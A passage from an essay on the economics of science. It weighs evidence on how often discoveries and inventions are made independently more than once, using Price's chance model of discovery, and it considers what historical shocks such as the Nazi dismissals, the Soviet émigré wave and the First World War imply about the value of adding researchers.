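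Inventors who produce similar patents may have talked to each other. Kang and Bekkers (2022), in *The determinants of parallel invention*, studied patents related to mobile phone standards, using the attendance lists of 77 meetings between 1999 and 2010. Engineers from rival firms met about every two months to work on the same technical problems. If the inventors had met in person, the chance that their patents were similar was up to about five times as high, although it still reached only 2.3 per cent. Engineers with similar projects may have been more likely to attend the same meetings, so the conversations may not have caused all of the increase. Even so, many of these inventions are hard to call independent.

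### Major inventions

Brian Potter, who writes about the history of technology, started from a list of famous inventions. For *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* (2025), he took about 190 inventions from 1800 to 1970 off Wikipedia's timeline of historic inventions and checked whether anyone else had worked on each of them. He accepted three kinds of duplicate:

- **A description that could plausibly have worked.** Julius Lilienfeld applied for a patent on something like a transistor in 1926, two decades before Bell Labs built one, although he almost certainly could not have made it work with the materials of his day.
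- **A serious attempt.** Wilhelm Ostwald tried to make ammonia with high pressure and a metal catalyst, as Fritz Haber and Carl Bosch later did, but failed.
- **A success or near-success.** Jack Kilby and Robert Noyce both patented integrated circuits in 1959.

By this standard, 105 of the inventions, or 55 per cent, had some kind of duplicate. In 72 cases, or 38 per cent, more than one inventor succeeded or came close. Stainless steel had seven discoverers in four countries, none of whom knew of the others. The rates were similar for electrical, chemical, mechanical and medical inventions and showed no clear trend over the 170 years, although the share with more than one success may have fallen in the twentieth century.

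Potter tried to leave out copies. For example, he didn't count Thomas Hancock's vulcanised rubber, because Hancock apparently started from a sample of Charles Goodyear's. But if the literature described two efforts as independent, Potter generally accepted that without investigating much further. He notes that independence is often impossible to settle and that many of his classifications are judgement calls.

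Putting the results side by side shows how little the studies have in common:

| Study | What it covers | What counts as the same | Rate | Main bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hagstrom | 1,947 academics, 1966 | the scientist's own judgement | 1.2% on current work, so about 2.5% per project | too low, because people drop scooped projects |
| Hill and Stein | protein structures, 1999–2017 | similar sequence, both finished before either was public | 2.9% of proteins; 5% of projects | too low, because it omits earlier scoops |
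| Painter and colleagues | 3,488 new terms in evolutionary medicine, 2007–2011 | same new term in the same year | 5.6%; perhaps 2–3% after correction | too high, because one author may write both papers |
| Bikard | biomedical papers in PubMed | papers often cited side by side | none (10,927 pairs) | unknown number of eligible papers |
| Patent interferences | 6.3 million US patents | official dispute over who invented first | 0.02% | too low, because most overlap never gets that far |
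| Clancy's estimate from blocked applications | US patents, over a decade | examiner cites the earlier patent | up to 8% | may include failed imitations |
| Potter | about 190 major inventions, 1800–1970 | workable description, serious attempt or success | 55%; 38% for successes and near-successes | too high for inventions in general, because all are famous |

### Why important discoveries have more duplicates

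Part of the spread comes from different definitions. Two protein projects count as a race only if both teams finish before either structure becomes public, and the archive usually keeps a structure secret for only two to six months. Potter, by contrast, accepts Lilienfeld's transistor, which was more than twenty years early. His labels are also broad, and a broad label covers more inventors, as Schmookler complained about the steamboat. Two steam turbines of different designs count as one invention on Potter's list, but they might not have overlapped enough for a patent interference.

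Still, differences in definition probably don't explain everything. Potter's stricter count of successes and near-successes gives a rate 13 times as high as the one for proteins. He suspects his rate is high partly because he looked only at the most important inventions, which presumably solve problems that attract many inventors.

The protein data support this explanation, with the advantage that one definition covers important and unimportant discoveries alike. Hill and Stein, in *Race to the Bottom*, argue that the projects with the highest scientific potential attract the most teams. Stein (2021), in a doctoral thesis partly written with Hill, reports that structures in the archive that looked more promising in advance did draw more competition, and that the teams working on them finished faster. According to Kellogg Insight's *Scientists Don’t Want to Get Scooped—and It’s Hurting Science*,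 teams deposited the most competitive proteins two months sooner than lower-priority ones. The rushed structures were also of lower quality.

The number of teams working on a problem can greatly affect the chance of a duplicate discovery. Suppose each rival team has a 3 per cent chance of finishing before the winner's result comes out. With one rival, the chance of a duplicate is 3 per cent, but with 20 independent rivals it is 46 per cent. So the same process can produce a rate like Hill and Stein's for an ordinary problem and one like Potter's for a famous problem. The average rate for science as a whole can also be low even if important discoveries are often duplicated. For example, if 1 per cent of discoveries are important and 40 per cent of those have duplicates, compared with 2 per cent of the rest, the overall rate is only 2.4 per cent.

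Fame could also inflate the figures for major inventions, because historians look harder for their forerunners. Potter knew that inventors in England and Scotland had made more than 30 attempts to build a mechanical reaper before Cyrus McCormick's only because someone had thought the history of reapers worth writing. If 30 people had tried to invent a kitchen gadget that was later forgotten, nobody would know. Potter acknowledges that a sample of minor inventions would be difficult to study for this reason.

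A problem can attract many competitors only if they recognise its importance beforehand. Clancy worries that few people work on discoveries whose value becomes clear only later, so researchers could easily miss them. Potter replies that his list includes both kinds of discovery, and the overall rate of duplication was still high. The need for a miners' safety lamp was obvious, for example, while people recognised the importance of electrical induction only afterwards. But he didn't calculate separate rates for the two groups, and he calls the evidence weak. The difference between the groups affects what the rates imply about adding researchers, because the new ones may all join races that are already crowded.

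### Papers that displace the same work

Potter classified inventions by hand, which nobody could do for millions of papers. Two studies from 2025 use citations to try to find duplicate breakthroughs automatically.

Li and colleagues claim in their subtitle that breakthroughs are "Multiple, Not Singular". They treat disruptive papers with the same most-cited reference as versions of one breakthrough. They chose their 12,564 papers from more than 40 million journal articles, requiring at least 100 citations and a disruption score above 0.2 on a scale from −1 to 1.

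The approach works well for Alonzo Church and Alan Turing. In 1936 both showed, by different routes, that no mechanical procedure can decide whether an arbitrary statement of formal logic is valid. Li and colleagues say that both reformulated Kurt Gödel's 1931 paper on the limits of formal proof. But Church and Turing's result didn't displace Gödel's theorem, which is a different one that logicians still teach.

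Li and colleagues' method can count different discoveries as the same one, because a single work can lead to many discoveries. They list John Nash's 1951 paper on non-cooperative games, whose most-cited reference is John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*. That book also contains a theory of how a rational person chooses between gambles. If a disruptive paper on how people really choose between gambles had the same most-cited reference, the method would count it as another version of Nash's discovery.

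Li and colleagues defend the method by reporting that a disruptive paper and its most-cited reference share a field 62 per cent of the time, compared with 1.5 per cent if fields were assigned at random. But there are only 292 fields, one of which covers all of molecular biology, so two papers in the same field can easily be about different things. Random assignment is also too weak a baseline, because scientists mostly cite their own field whether or not their work is disruptive. A better comparison would be how often an ordinary paper shares a field with its most-cited reference.

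Two papers that share a reference aren't necessarily simultaneous or independent. The second may have appeared decades later, and its authors may have built on the first. Li and colleagues describe multiples as papers that "independently displace the same reference", but in the caption to their main chart they write that multiple discoveries are "not independent".

The data also don't show what share of all breakthroughs are multiples, because they include only multiples. Li and colleagues compare 624 multiple breakthroughs with Merton's 264 cases, Simonton's 1,434, and 880 from the Protein Data Bank. In all four collections, most groups are small and a few are very large, with more large groups than a simple chance model predicts. This could be because some problems attract more researchers than others.

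To estimate how often breakthroughs are made more than once, we also need to know how many papers each of the 624 cases contains. If all the cases are groups drawn from the 12,564 papers and each group has just two, they account for 10 per cent of the papers, and the other 90 per cent could be discoveries made only once. If the groups average 20 papers, they account for nearly all of them. A distribution with mostly small groups makes a share near 10 per cent more likely, which would mean that most breakthroughs are made only once, at least by this measure.

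### The Higgs mechanism

The other 2025 study, *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (Kim, Kojaku and Ahn), found that the disruption score is least reliable when two papers report the same discovery. One of its main examples is the Higgs mechanism. In 1964, François Englert and Robert Brout in Brussels and Peter Higgs in Edinburgh independently proposed how certain particles could acquire mass from a field that fills all of space.

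Higgs's paper cites Englert and Brout's. Physicists who want to give everyone credit cite both papers, and the disruption score treats each such joint citation as a sign that Higgs's paper did not replace the work it cites. Higgs's paper scores −0.27, among the lowest 0.1 per cent of papers. Without that single reference, it would have scored 0.28, in the top 1.3 per cent.

Englert and Brout's score is 0.15. Both papers therefore fall below the cut-off of 0.2 that Li and colleagues used, and unless the scores are very different in their database, their method would leave out one of the clearest multiples in modern physics. It would also leave out the discovery of the J/ψ meson, a particle that teams led by Burton Richter and Samuel Ting announced on the same day in November 1974. The teams cited each other, and both papers have negative scores. The cut-off thus tends to exclude co-discoverers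 who cite one another, while grouping papers by a shared reference can put unrelated ones together, so it is unclear whether the method counts too many multiples or too few.

Kim and colleagues replace the score with an *embedding*, which places papers in an abstract space so that those with similar citation links lie close together. Their program follows long chains of citations and gives each paper two positions, one based on the work it draws on and the other on the later work that uses it. A paper counts as disruptive if these positions are far apart. On this measure, Higgs's paper and Englert and Brout's both rank in about the top 4 per cent.

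The second position can also be used to look for twins. If two papers have very close second positions, later scientists use them in much the same way, whether or not the papers cite each other. The two Higgs mechanism papers are nearest neighbours by this measure, and so are the two J/ψ meson papers.

Kim and colleagues first noticed such cases among 302 Nobel-winning papers. They examined the ten papers on which the old and new measures disagreed most, and all ten reported either a simultaneous discovery or a discovery that had been split between two papers by the same authors. Duplicates therefore occur even among Nobel-winning papers, but these ten can't be used to estimate how often, because they were the papers most likely to have a duplicate.

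Kim and colleagues then searched 332,518 articles from the American Physical Society's journals for pairs that were closest to each other and came out in the same year. They found 18,417 candidate pairs, too many to check by hand, so they checked only the 80 papers with more than 300 citations and classed 64 of them (80 per cent) as simultaneous discoveries.

That figure is too high to compare with the other rates. In 30 of the 64 papers, the same authors had published one discovery in more than one article, which doesn't show that anyone else would have found it. Only 34 papers, or 43 per cent of those checked, had an independent counterpart. The evidence for independence is that the authors mention the other work. In a 2013 paper, for example, Hirokazu Miyake and colleagues say that they had recently become aware of similar work by another group. Authors who write such a note knew of their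 rivals before publication, so readers have to take their word that the news came too late to influence the research.

Even 43 per cent is only the share of highly cited candidates that turned out to be independent twins. The rate for important physics papers would be the 34 divided by all the papers in those journals with more than 300 citations, including those that never became candidates.

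## What duplicated discoveries imply about adding researchers

Most extra researchers should find something new if only 2 or 3 per cent of ordinary discoveries have a second discoverer. But if the share is 38 per cent, as on Potter's list of famous inventions, many newcomers would repeat what somebody else was about to finish. Derek Price's chance model of duplicate discovery quantifies this effect.

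### Price's orchard

In lectures published in 1963, Price imagined 1,000 blindfolded people each reaching at random for one of 1,000 apples on a tree. The apples are discoveries that existing tools and knowledge have put within reach, and the pickers are researchers or teams. On average, nobody reaches for 368 of the apples, one person reaches for each of another 368, and two or more people reach for each of the remaining 264, so the 1,000 pickers bring home only 632 different apples.

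More generally, let N be the number of searchers, M the number of ready discoveries, and x = N/M the number of searchers per discovery. One searcher misses a given discovery with probability 1 − 1/M. All N of them miss it with probability (1 − 1/M)^N, which is very close to e^(−x) when M is large. The number of different discoveries is then

**D = M(1 − e^(−x))**

The next step goes beyond Price and does not come from a published study. It is ordinary calculus applied to his model. When N rises by one per cent, D rises by

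**x / (e^x − 1) per cent**

and this is also the share of discoveries that are singletons.

The orchard shows why the two are the same. Each of the 1,000 pickers has a 36.8 per cent chance of being alone at an apple. Each newcomer has practically the same chance of reaching an apple that nobody else is holding, so ten newcomers (one per cent more pickers) add about 3.7 apples to the 632. That is a rise of 0.58 per cent, or 58 per cent of the rise in pickers. The share of apples with only one picker is also 58 per cent (368 out of 632).

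Doubling both the number of searchers (N) and the number of discoveries ready to be made (M) doubles the number made (D). The percentage increases in D from a 1 per cent rise in N alone and a 1 per cent rise in M alone must therefore add up to 1 per cent. The increase from N is the share of that 1 per cent that matches the share of discoveries made only once, so the increase from M matches the share that are multiples.

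| Multiples as a share of discoveries | Searchers per ready discovery (x) | Gain from 1% more searchers | Gain from a 1% larger pool | Discoveries if searchers rise tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.06 | 0.97% | 0.03% | 7.7 times as many |
| 42% (Price's orchard) | 1 | 0.58% | 0.42% | 1.6 times as many |
| 50% | 1.26 | 0.50% | 0.50% | 1.4 times as many |

If progress means the number of different discoveries, and duplication is the only thing that lowers λ, then the third column is λ. Queues for equipment, problems that people can't split up and less able recruits would all lower λ further. So a 3 per cent rate of multiples suggests only that duplication doesn't lower λ much, not that λ is 0.97.

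In the model, when searchers greatly outnumber the discoveries ready to be made, extra researchers only duplicate others' work. People usually drew that conclusion from the historical lists without the condition. But even in Price's orchard, where 42 per cent of the discoveries are multiples, more than a third of newcomers find something that everyone else missed.

The last column shows that a constant λ overstates the gains from large increases in the number of searchers. If λ stayed at 0.97, ten times as many searchers would make 9.3 times as many discoveries, but the model gives 7.7 times as many because the newcomers also duplicate each other's work. A hundred times as many searchers make only 17 times as many discoveries, because by then hardly anything is left to find.

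The formula uses the share of discoveries made more than once, which differs from the share of scientists who had a rival. In Price's orchard, 42 per cent of the picked apples are picked by more than one person, but 63 per cent of the pickers share an apple. Putting the share of scientists into the formula by mistake would give 0.37 instead of 0.58.

### Rivals who stopped early

The formula holds only if every duplicate is recorded, but forestalled multiples leave little or no trace. If there are two of them for every recorded multiple, a recorded rate of 3 per cent becomes 9 per cent, and λ falls from 0.97 to 0.91. For λ to fall to 0.5, there would have to be about 16 forestalled multiples for each recorded one. The protein archive suggests there are fewer than two, although it omits teams that gave up without depositing anything.

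A researcher who learns partway through that a rival has already made the discovery also wastes less work than one who finishes, because they can switch to another problem and lose only the time already spent. If researchers heard of every discovery instantly and could switch without losing any time, nobody would duplicate anything until the problems ran out. So even the corrected figure of 0.91 probably overstates the damage.

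### Crowded problems

A bigger worry is that the formula weights every discovery equally, although researchers tend to duplicate the important ones. Clancy reports that papers on proteins with more than one discoverer received 26 citations within five years, compared with 17 for the rest. The most popular group of similar proteins attracted almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group.

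If newcomers choose problems in the same way as everyone else, λ weighted by importance is the share of total *value* that comes from singletons. Weighting by citations raises the multiples' share for proteins from 2.9 to a little over 4 per cent, so λ barely changes. But citations may understate how unequal discoveries are. In the earlier example, 1 per cent of discoveries are important, and 40 per cent of these are multiples, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. If the important ones account for half of all progress, λ is 0.79 when weighted by importance, compared with 0.98 by a plain count.

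Newcomers might also choose differently. In the same example, someone who joins the search for important discoveries has a 39 per cent chance of finding something that nobody else finds, compared with 96 per cent elsewhere. An administrator who sends every new recruit to the famous problems will get much more duplication than past rates suggest. (Whether that's a mistake depends on how much more the famous problems are worth.)

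### Where new apples come from

In Price's model, each picker reaches only once, but real research continues, and discoveries make other discoveries possible. The long-run effect of adding researchers depends heavily on how the pool of possible discoveries refills, which we can't infer from the rate of multiples.

Suppose a field has been making discoveries at a steady rate, 3 per cent of them multiples, and its number of searchers then grows tenfold. In the first round, meaning the time a typical project takes, the field makes 7.7 times as many discoveries as before. If each discovery puts one new discovery within reach, the pool never shrinks, so the field keeps making 7.7 times as many for as long as the extra people stay.

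If new discoveries come within reach only when outsiders supply new instruments, at the same rate as before, the newcomers quickly use up the field's backlog of ready discoveries, about 17 rounds' worth. Discoveries run at 7.7 times the old rate in the first round, then 6.5, 4.2 and 1.5 times, and return to the old rate in the fifth. After that, losing half of the workforce would reduce the number of discoveries by less than one per cent.

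So the same 3 per cent is compatible with either a permanent acceleration or a short burst. The discoveries that followed the telescope and the spectroscope look more like the short burst, but they came from new instruments rather than new people. Real fields presumably refill in both ways.

### Better tools that act like more people

The fourth column of the table does not measure the value of instruments. In Price's orchard every picker gets an apple, but real researchers often fail. If each searcher has a probability p of finding anything, the results depend on pN/M, so an instrument that raises p has the same effect as a proportional increase in N. In a field with 3 per cent multiples, raising p by one per cent yields 0.97 per cent more discoveries, the same as adding one per cent more staff.

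An instrument enlarges M only if it brings new discoveries within reach. Some cases are hard to classify. Chemists could have isolated caesium before the spectroscope, but their chance of success was very low, so the spectroscope could be said to have enlarged M or to have had the same effect as adding chemists. Better indexes can also enlarge M, by revealing connections that nobody could have made before, or have the effect of adding researchers, by saving readers time.

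A low rate of duplicated discoveries suggests that researchers are doing little searching relative to how much there is to find. It doesn't show whether hiring more researchers or giving them better equipment is the cheaper way to increase the amount of searching.

### How well chance fits the lists

Price offered his model to explain Merton's data, so we can check whether it fits. Of Merton's 264 multiples, 179 had two discoverers, 51 had three, 17 had four, 6 had five and 11 had six or more. The last column below shows a variation of the model in which some apples are easier to reach, and so more popular, than others. Popularity follows an exponential distribution, so about one apple in twenty is more than three times as popular as the average.

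| Discoverers | Merton's list | Price's orchard | Orchard with unequal apples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | unknown | 368 | 500 |
| 1 | not counted | 368 | 250 |
| 2 | 179 | 184 | 125 |
| 3 | 51 | 61 | 63 |
| 4 | 17 | 15 | 31 |
| 5 | 6 | 3 | 16 |
| 6 or more | 11 | fewer than 1 | 16 |

Price's column is close to Merton's for discoveries with up to four discoverers. Dean Simonton, the psychologist who compiled the list of 1,434 multiples, examined the fit more carefully in 1978. He used the Poisson distribution, the general form of Price's model, which gives the probability of 0, 1, 2 or more events when each happens independently at a known average rate. In *Abstracts 1-199*, a collection of summaries of his publications, he reports that the distribution predicts almost all the variation in the lists of Merton and of Ogburn and Thomas.

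That match is less impressive than it sounds, because most of the variation in Merton's counts is the drop from 179 to 51 to 17, which many steeply falling curves would reproduce. The model fails where its prediction is riskier. Two of Merton's cases had nine discoverers each, but the model predicts only about one apple with nine hands on it in every 900 of Price's orchards.

We can also check the model by estimating x from neighbouring rows. In a Poisson distribution, the number of triplets divided by the number of doublets is x/3, quadruplets divided by triplets is x/4, and so on, so every pair of rows should give roughly the same x. Merton's counts give 0.9, 1.3 and 1.8. Some of this rise is noise, since there are only six quintuplets, but we would expect a rise if some problems attracted far more people than others.

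### Luck and inevitability

Simonton concluded from the fit that if about one searcher per discovery is typical, then over a third of the discoveries within reach are never made. He called these "nulltons". He argued that progress is therefore largely indeterminate, and that luck matters too much for either great genius or social determinism to be a good explanation. A year later he compared the three explanations using 579 multiples and the careers of 789 scientists and inventors. Chance did best, followed by the *zeitgeist*, the idea that the state of society and science makes discoveries inevitable.

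I think chance and the zeitgeist are compatible, at least in Price's model, although Simonton calls them strikingly incompatible in *Creativity in Science*. Each picker chooses an apple at random, but the chance that somebody takes a given apple is 63 per cent with one picker per apple, 95 per cent with three and over 99 per cent with five. Merton's condition for inevitability included a sufficient number of investigators, which in the model is about three or more per discovery. Adding researchers can therefore make a discovery nearly certain rather than a matter of luck.

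The number of researchers needed depends on the problem. Simonton describes an informal experiment by the cognitive psychologist Herbert Simon. On eight occasions, Simon asked a colleague over lunch for a smooth function to fit data that followed a straight line at small values and an exponential curve at large ones. Five of the eight found an answer within minutes. It was Max Planck's formula for the radiation from a hot body, which helped to found quantum theory.

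At that success rate, three mathematicians have a 95 per cent chance of finding the formula, so a fourth would rarely be needed. But Simon had already solved much of the problem by turning a question in physics into a puzzle about curves. His colleagues had also learned their mathematics long after Planck published the formula, and could have half-remembered it. Planck himself found it in October 1900, soon after a colleague told him about new measurements at long wavelengths. In this case, good data seem to have been scarcer than people able to fit a curve.

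### News, fashion and the long tail

In 1983, the sociologists Augustine Brannigan and Richard Wanner published two papers disputing the chance explanation, one of them listed in the IsisCB bibliography with the subtitle "A test of the communication theory". According to Simonton's summary, they argued that communication between scientists explains the numbers better than luck does. In the simple Poisson model, one scientist making a discovery doesn't change the chance that another will make it too. Brannigan and Wanner preferred a model with negative *contagion*, in which each discovery makes another discovery of the same thing less likely, as one would expect if rivals stop when they hear the news.

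Simonton replied in 1986 that the contagion was too small to matter much and ran in the wrong direction. Negative contagion should make the number of discoverers vary less from one discovery to the next than it would by chance, with a variance below the mean. He found a variance slightly above the mean in his own data, in Merton's, and in Ogburn and Thomas's. Both models also implied that over a third of the discoveries that are ready to be made go unmade.

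The reply works against that particular model, but it doesn't show that news is unimportant. News could stop many rivals while fashion draws others to the same few problems, and the totals would show only the net effect. List compilers are also more likely to hear about a discovery with nine claimants than one with two, which would hide negative contagion if it existed. Simonton himself thought the lists missed many multiples with few discoverers.

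Another of his papers from 1986 is more damaging to the whole approach. He ran six computer simulations, adding features such as discoveries running out, scientists hearing of each other's successes and failures, and some discoveries being easier than others. All six produced the same distribution of multiples but differed in how many discoveries nobody made. Extra researchers would be looking for those unmade discoveries, so even a perfect fit to the multiples does not show how much a large increase in researchers could achieve.

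The 2025 paper by Li and colleagues reopened the question of whether a Poisson distribution fits the data, because all four collections they compared have a long tail, with more heavily duplicated discoveries than that distribution predicts. The protein races show the same pattern on a smaller scale. With 5 per cent of projects in a race, about 2 per cent of races would involve more than two teams if every protein were equally popular, but the actual figure is 5.6 per cent.

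Li and colleagues argue that the long tail contradicts the mathematics of the Poisson model but supports Merton's belief that discoveries are inevitable. But a long tail caused by unequal popularity would be evidence against inevitability. In the table above, making the apples unequal raises the number that nobody picks from 368 to 500, because more pickers crowd around the same few. A long tail could also come from positive contagion, where people join a search because others have. In their simplest versions, contagion and unequal popularity produce exactly the same distribution, so counts alone can't distinguish them.

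The rule linking λ to singletons holds even when problems are unequally popular, as long as newcomers spread themselves across problems as the existing researchers do. In the unequal orchard, half of the apples picked are singletons, and one per cent more pickers find 0.5 per cent more apples. But when popularity is unequal, the number of singletons can't be worked out from a list of multiples. Merton's list fits an x of about 1, which implies that 42 per cent of discoveries are multiples. That is near Potter's 38 per cent for famous inventions, but more than ten times the rate for proteins. Applying Price's orchard to ordinary research would greatly underestimate what extra researchers can find.

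### How long a missed discovery stays missed

If a scientist abandons an idea, duplication rates can also help to estimate how long it will be before somebody else has it.

Clancy roughly estimates the probability that an idea would still be unpublished after 20 years by treating the chance of being scooped as a yearly chance of rediscovery. If that chance is 3 per cent a year, the probability is 0.97^20, or 54 per cent. At 2 per cent a year, it is 67 per cent. If the 2 or 3 per cent applies to a two-year project instead, the probability is 74 to 82 per cent. Clancy's upper estimate for patents, 8 per cent per decade, gives about 85 per cent.

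These figures cast some doubt on the claim that somebody else would soon have made most discoveries. But an important idea with a 10 per cent yearly chance of rediscovery has only a 12 per cent chance of going 20 years without being rediscovered. Clancy concludes that the main trunk of knowledge is fairly robust to the loss of any one person, but the branches and twigs are not.

The calculation assumes that the yearly chance stays constant. Clancy notes that it could rise as scientists fill in the surrounding knowledge, or fall as they move on to other subjects. If the chance also varies between ideas, more of them will go unfound for a long time than the average suggests. Suppose that one idea in ten has a 12 per cent yearly chance and the rest have 2 per cent. The average is still 3 per cent, but the share still unfound after 20 years is 61 per cent rather than 54. The true share could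 well be higher, because researchers measured these rates on ideas that at least one team had already had, and the ideas that nobody has had are probably the ones few people are looking for.

If the chance of rediscovery depends on the number of people looking, extra researchers shorten the wait. These are the effects of doubling them, assuming that they spread out in proportion:

| Yearly chance before doubling | Unfound after 20 years, before | Unfound after 20 years, after | Typical (median) wait, before | Typical (median) wait, after |
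|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 54% | 30% | 23 years | 11 years |
| 10% | 12% | 1.5% | 7 years | 3 years |

The extra researchers bring an ordinary idea forward by about eleven years and a popular one by only about three. The telephone, which had two inventors on the same day, would arrive hardly any sooner. The largest gains would come from ideas whose importance nobody could see in advance, which Clancy considers the most fragile part of science. Extra researchers would bring those forward only if some of them worked on subjects that didn't look promising.

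## What happened when scientists, equipment or access to knowledge changed

Between 1933 and 1945, universities in Germany and Austria lost a tenth of their researchers and a tenth of their laboratories. What happened to their work can help show how much each kind of loss harms science, which rates of duplication can't.

### Dismissals and bombs

In April 1933, the Nazi government passed a law to remove Jews and political opponents from the civil service, including university professors. Austrian universities did the same after Germany annexed the country in 1938. Some departments lost nobody, while Göttingen, probably the world's leading centre for mathematics, lost more than half of its mathematicians. A decade later, Allied bombers destroyed university buildings just as unevenly, because they were mostly aiming at factories, railways and city centres. Whether a chemistry institute survived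 depended more on its location than on its research.

Waldinger (2016), in *Bombs, brains, and science*, used these two events to compare the value of scientists with that of buildings and equipment. Losing 10 per cent of its scientists reduced a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations in the short run, and the loss persisted in the long run. Losing 10 per cent of its physical capital reduced output by 0.05 standard deviations, and that loss did not persist. (A standard deviation measures how widely departments differ from one another. If their output followed a bell curve, an average department would drop from the 50th percentile to the 42nd after losing a tenth of its scientists, but only to the 48th after losing a tenth of its buildings.)

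If we take the evidence at face value, people mattered four times as much as physical capital, so λ would be roughly four times κ in the version of the ideas production function with a separate term for instruments.

*What Do Lab Disasters Tell Us about the Importance of Physical Capital* (Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition, 2021) summarises a study of fires, floods and explosions at research institutions. Scientists who lost specialised equipment suffered a substantial and persistent fall in output, whereas Waldinger found that the effect of bombed buildings did not persist. Explosions may be more common in badly run laboratories, so this comparison isn't perfect either. Still, the two studies are compatible if unusual equipment is harder to replace than ordinary buildings. A physicist whose institute has lost its roof can borrow a room, but one who has lost a specially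 built apparatus may need years to make another.

Scientists were hard to replace too. A department could rebuild a laboratory within a few years, perhaps with better equipment than before, but it could not readily find another scientist as good as Max Born, the quantum physicist whom Göttingen had dismissed. Waldinger attributes much of the lasting damage to hiring, because departments that had lost good scientists found it harder to attract others.

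The world lost less than these departments did. Many of the dismissed scientists kept working in Britain or the United States, and good recruits who avoided a weakened department presumably went to stronger ones. A department's output also falls when its members leave, even if someone elsewhere soon makes the discoveries they would have made. The study therefore gives good evidence about what makes a department productive, but much weaker evidence about λ for science as a whole.

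### Soviet mathematicians in the United States

By contrast, American mathematics gained researchers when the Soviet Union collapsed. More than 1,000 Soviet mathematicians emigrated, and 336 of them settled in the United States. In *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*, Borjas and Doran compared Americans by how much their earlier work overlapped with Soviet specialities. Americans who worked on differential equations, the favourite Soviet subject, suddenly had many new rivals and people to learn from, while statisticians had few of either because Soviet mathematicians had published only six papers on statistics for every 100 American ones.

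The Americans with the most overlap published less after 1992 than expected from their earlier careers. They were also less likely to write a very highly cited paper, and the weaker ones were more likely to move to a lower-ranked institution or stop publishing.

Borjas and Doran put the loss at 2.2 papers over 17 years, about a third of what the average American published. I think this is misleading about the average American, because it is the difference between somebody whose work overlapped completely and somebody whose work was unrelated. On their scale, where complete overlap is 1, none of the ten most prolific Americans scored above 0.63, and thesis advisers averaged 0.09. At 0.09, the predicted loss is about 0.2 papers, or 3 per cent.

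For the effect of adding researchers, the total matters more than the losses of particular people. Borjas and Doran forecast how many papers American mathematicians would have published without the Soviet arrivals, using two methods that cover different periods:

| Papers per year | Forecast without the Soviets | Americans' actual papers | Émigrés' papers | Actual total compared with forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
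| 1992–1999 | 9,482 | 8,875 | 371 | 236 fewer |
| 1992–2008 | 7,548 | 7,399 | 433 | 284 more |

Neither total differs significantly from the forecast, and Borjas and Doran conclude there is no evidence that the newcomers greatly enlarged American mathematics. But the forecasts aren't precise enough to show that the newcomers added nothing. In the second row, the 95 per cent margin of error is about 330 papers either way, so the result is compatible with the émigrés adding every paper they wrote (433 more than forecast) or none of them.

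The first row suggests that the Soviet arrivals displaced some American work, but it relies on a forecast extrapolated from careers before 1992. The Americans with the least exposure to Soviet competition published 39 per cent more than it predicted. The arrivals should hardly have affected them, so an error that large makes it hard to put much weight on a difference of 2 or 3 per cent in the total.

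The bigger problem is that the number of jobs hardly changed. Mathematics departments that granted doctorates had 6,008 full-time faculty with PhDs in 1990–91 and 6,147 in 1994–95, and the number fell slightly at the 82 best departments. Unemployment among new American PhDs in mathematics reached 12 per cent in 1991. Arthur Jaffe, who chaired the Harvard mathematics department, and Derek Bok, the university's president, asked 54 foundations for money to help Soviet mathematicians settle in the United States, and all of them refused.

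S, the number of people doing research, barely rose because strong mathematicians took posts that other people would have held. Some of the people they displaced went to Wall Street. An experiment like this could have produced the same total whether λ was 1 or 0.

The newcomers also brought knowledge. The share of American citations that went to Soviet research roughly tripled, and Americans began to cite even old Soviet papers more. Borjas and Doran therefore observed a change in records as well as in people. In principle, the new ideas should have made Americans more productive, but the most exposed Americans published less, which suggests that competition for jobs and journal space was strong.

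After 1992, students with a Soviet adviser published 0.2 to 0.3 more papers a year than those with an American one, but only 3 per cent of students had a Soviet adviser. Students whose American advisers had Soviet-style research interests published less. By Borjas and Doran's rough estimate, the net effect was a small loss.

### Chemists who fled Germany

Immigrant scientists had a much more positive effect on American chemistry. In a 2014 study of Jewish chemists who fled Nazi Germany for the United States, Petra Moser, Alessandra Voena and Fabian Waldinger compared American patents in the émigrés' fields with those in the fields of other German chemists. After 1933, patenting by American inventors rose by 31 per cent in the émigrés' fields relative to the others.

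The main doubt is whether the émigrés chose fields that were about to grow anyway, since a chemist looking for work abroad has good reason to take up whatever local companies are hiring for. Moser and her co-authors tried to address this by using the fields in which dismissed chemists had worked before 1933, when they could not have chosen them with the American market in mind. They still found a substantial increase.

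Most of the increase came from American inventors who were new to those fields, and the inventors already working in them did not become noticeably more productive. If the new inventors would otherwise have worked in another branch of chemistry, the émigrés redirected American research more than they enlarged it, and the comparison between fields overstates the gain. If companies hired extra chemists to follow up the émigrés' ideas, the gain was real, but some of it came from having more American researchers.

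The results may differ from those in mathematics because chemical companies could expand their laboratories to pursue a promising new subject, while university mathematics departments in the 1990s had a nearly fixed number of posts. Extra researchers can only add to a field's work if somebody pays for them. Neither study could measure what the same émigrés would have done in the other labour market.

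### Journals that arrived a year late

The First World War cut off many scientists from foreign research without moving them or destroying their equipment. Before the war, a leading German chemistry journal reached the Harvard library about 26 days after publication. By 1917 the delay was about 500 days, and in the early 1920s it was still around 100. Allied scientists also kept Germans and Austrians out of most international meetings after the war. Germany had sent 70 delegates to the International Congress of Mathematicians in 1912 but sent none in 1920 or 1924, because the organisers did not invite any.

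Clancy describes a 2018 study in which Alessandro Iaria, Carlo Schwarz and Fabian Waldinger used this split to measure the value of access to research. The share of citations that went to papers from the other side fell by 85 per cent relative to the prewar share. Scientists continued to cite enemy papers from before the war, which suggests that the fall wasn't caused by a refusal to cite the enemy.

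Iaria and his co-authors then compared scientists in fields that had relied on the best foreign research with scientists in fields that had relied on domestic research. After 1914, the first group published fewer papers in leading journals, produced less research that later earned a Nobel nomination, and coined fewer of the scientific terms that later appeared in patents. The losses were larger in fields that had depended on the top 1 per cent of foreign papers than in those that had depended on the top 3 per cent. This is strong evidence that access to knowledge affects the rate of progress even when the scientists stay the same.

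The war also sent scientists to the front or into weapons research, and fields that depended on foreign work may have suffered more from this than others. The split ended both conversations at conferences and deliveries of journals, so the study can't show which mattered more.

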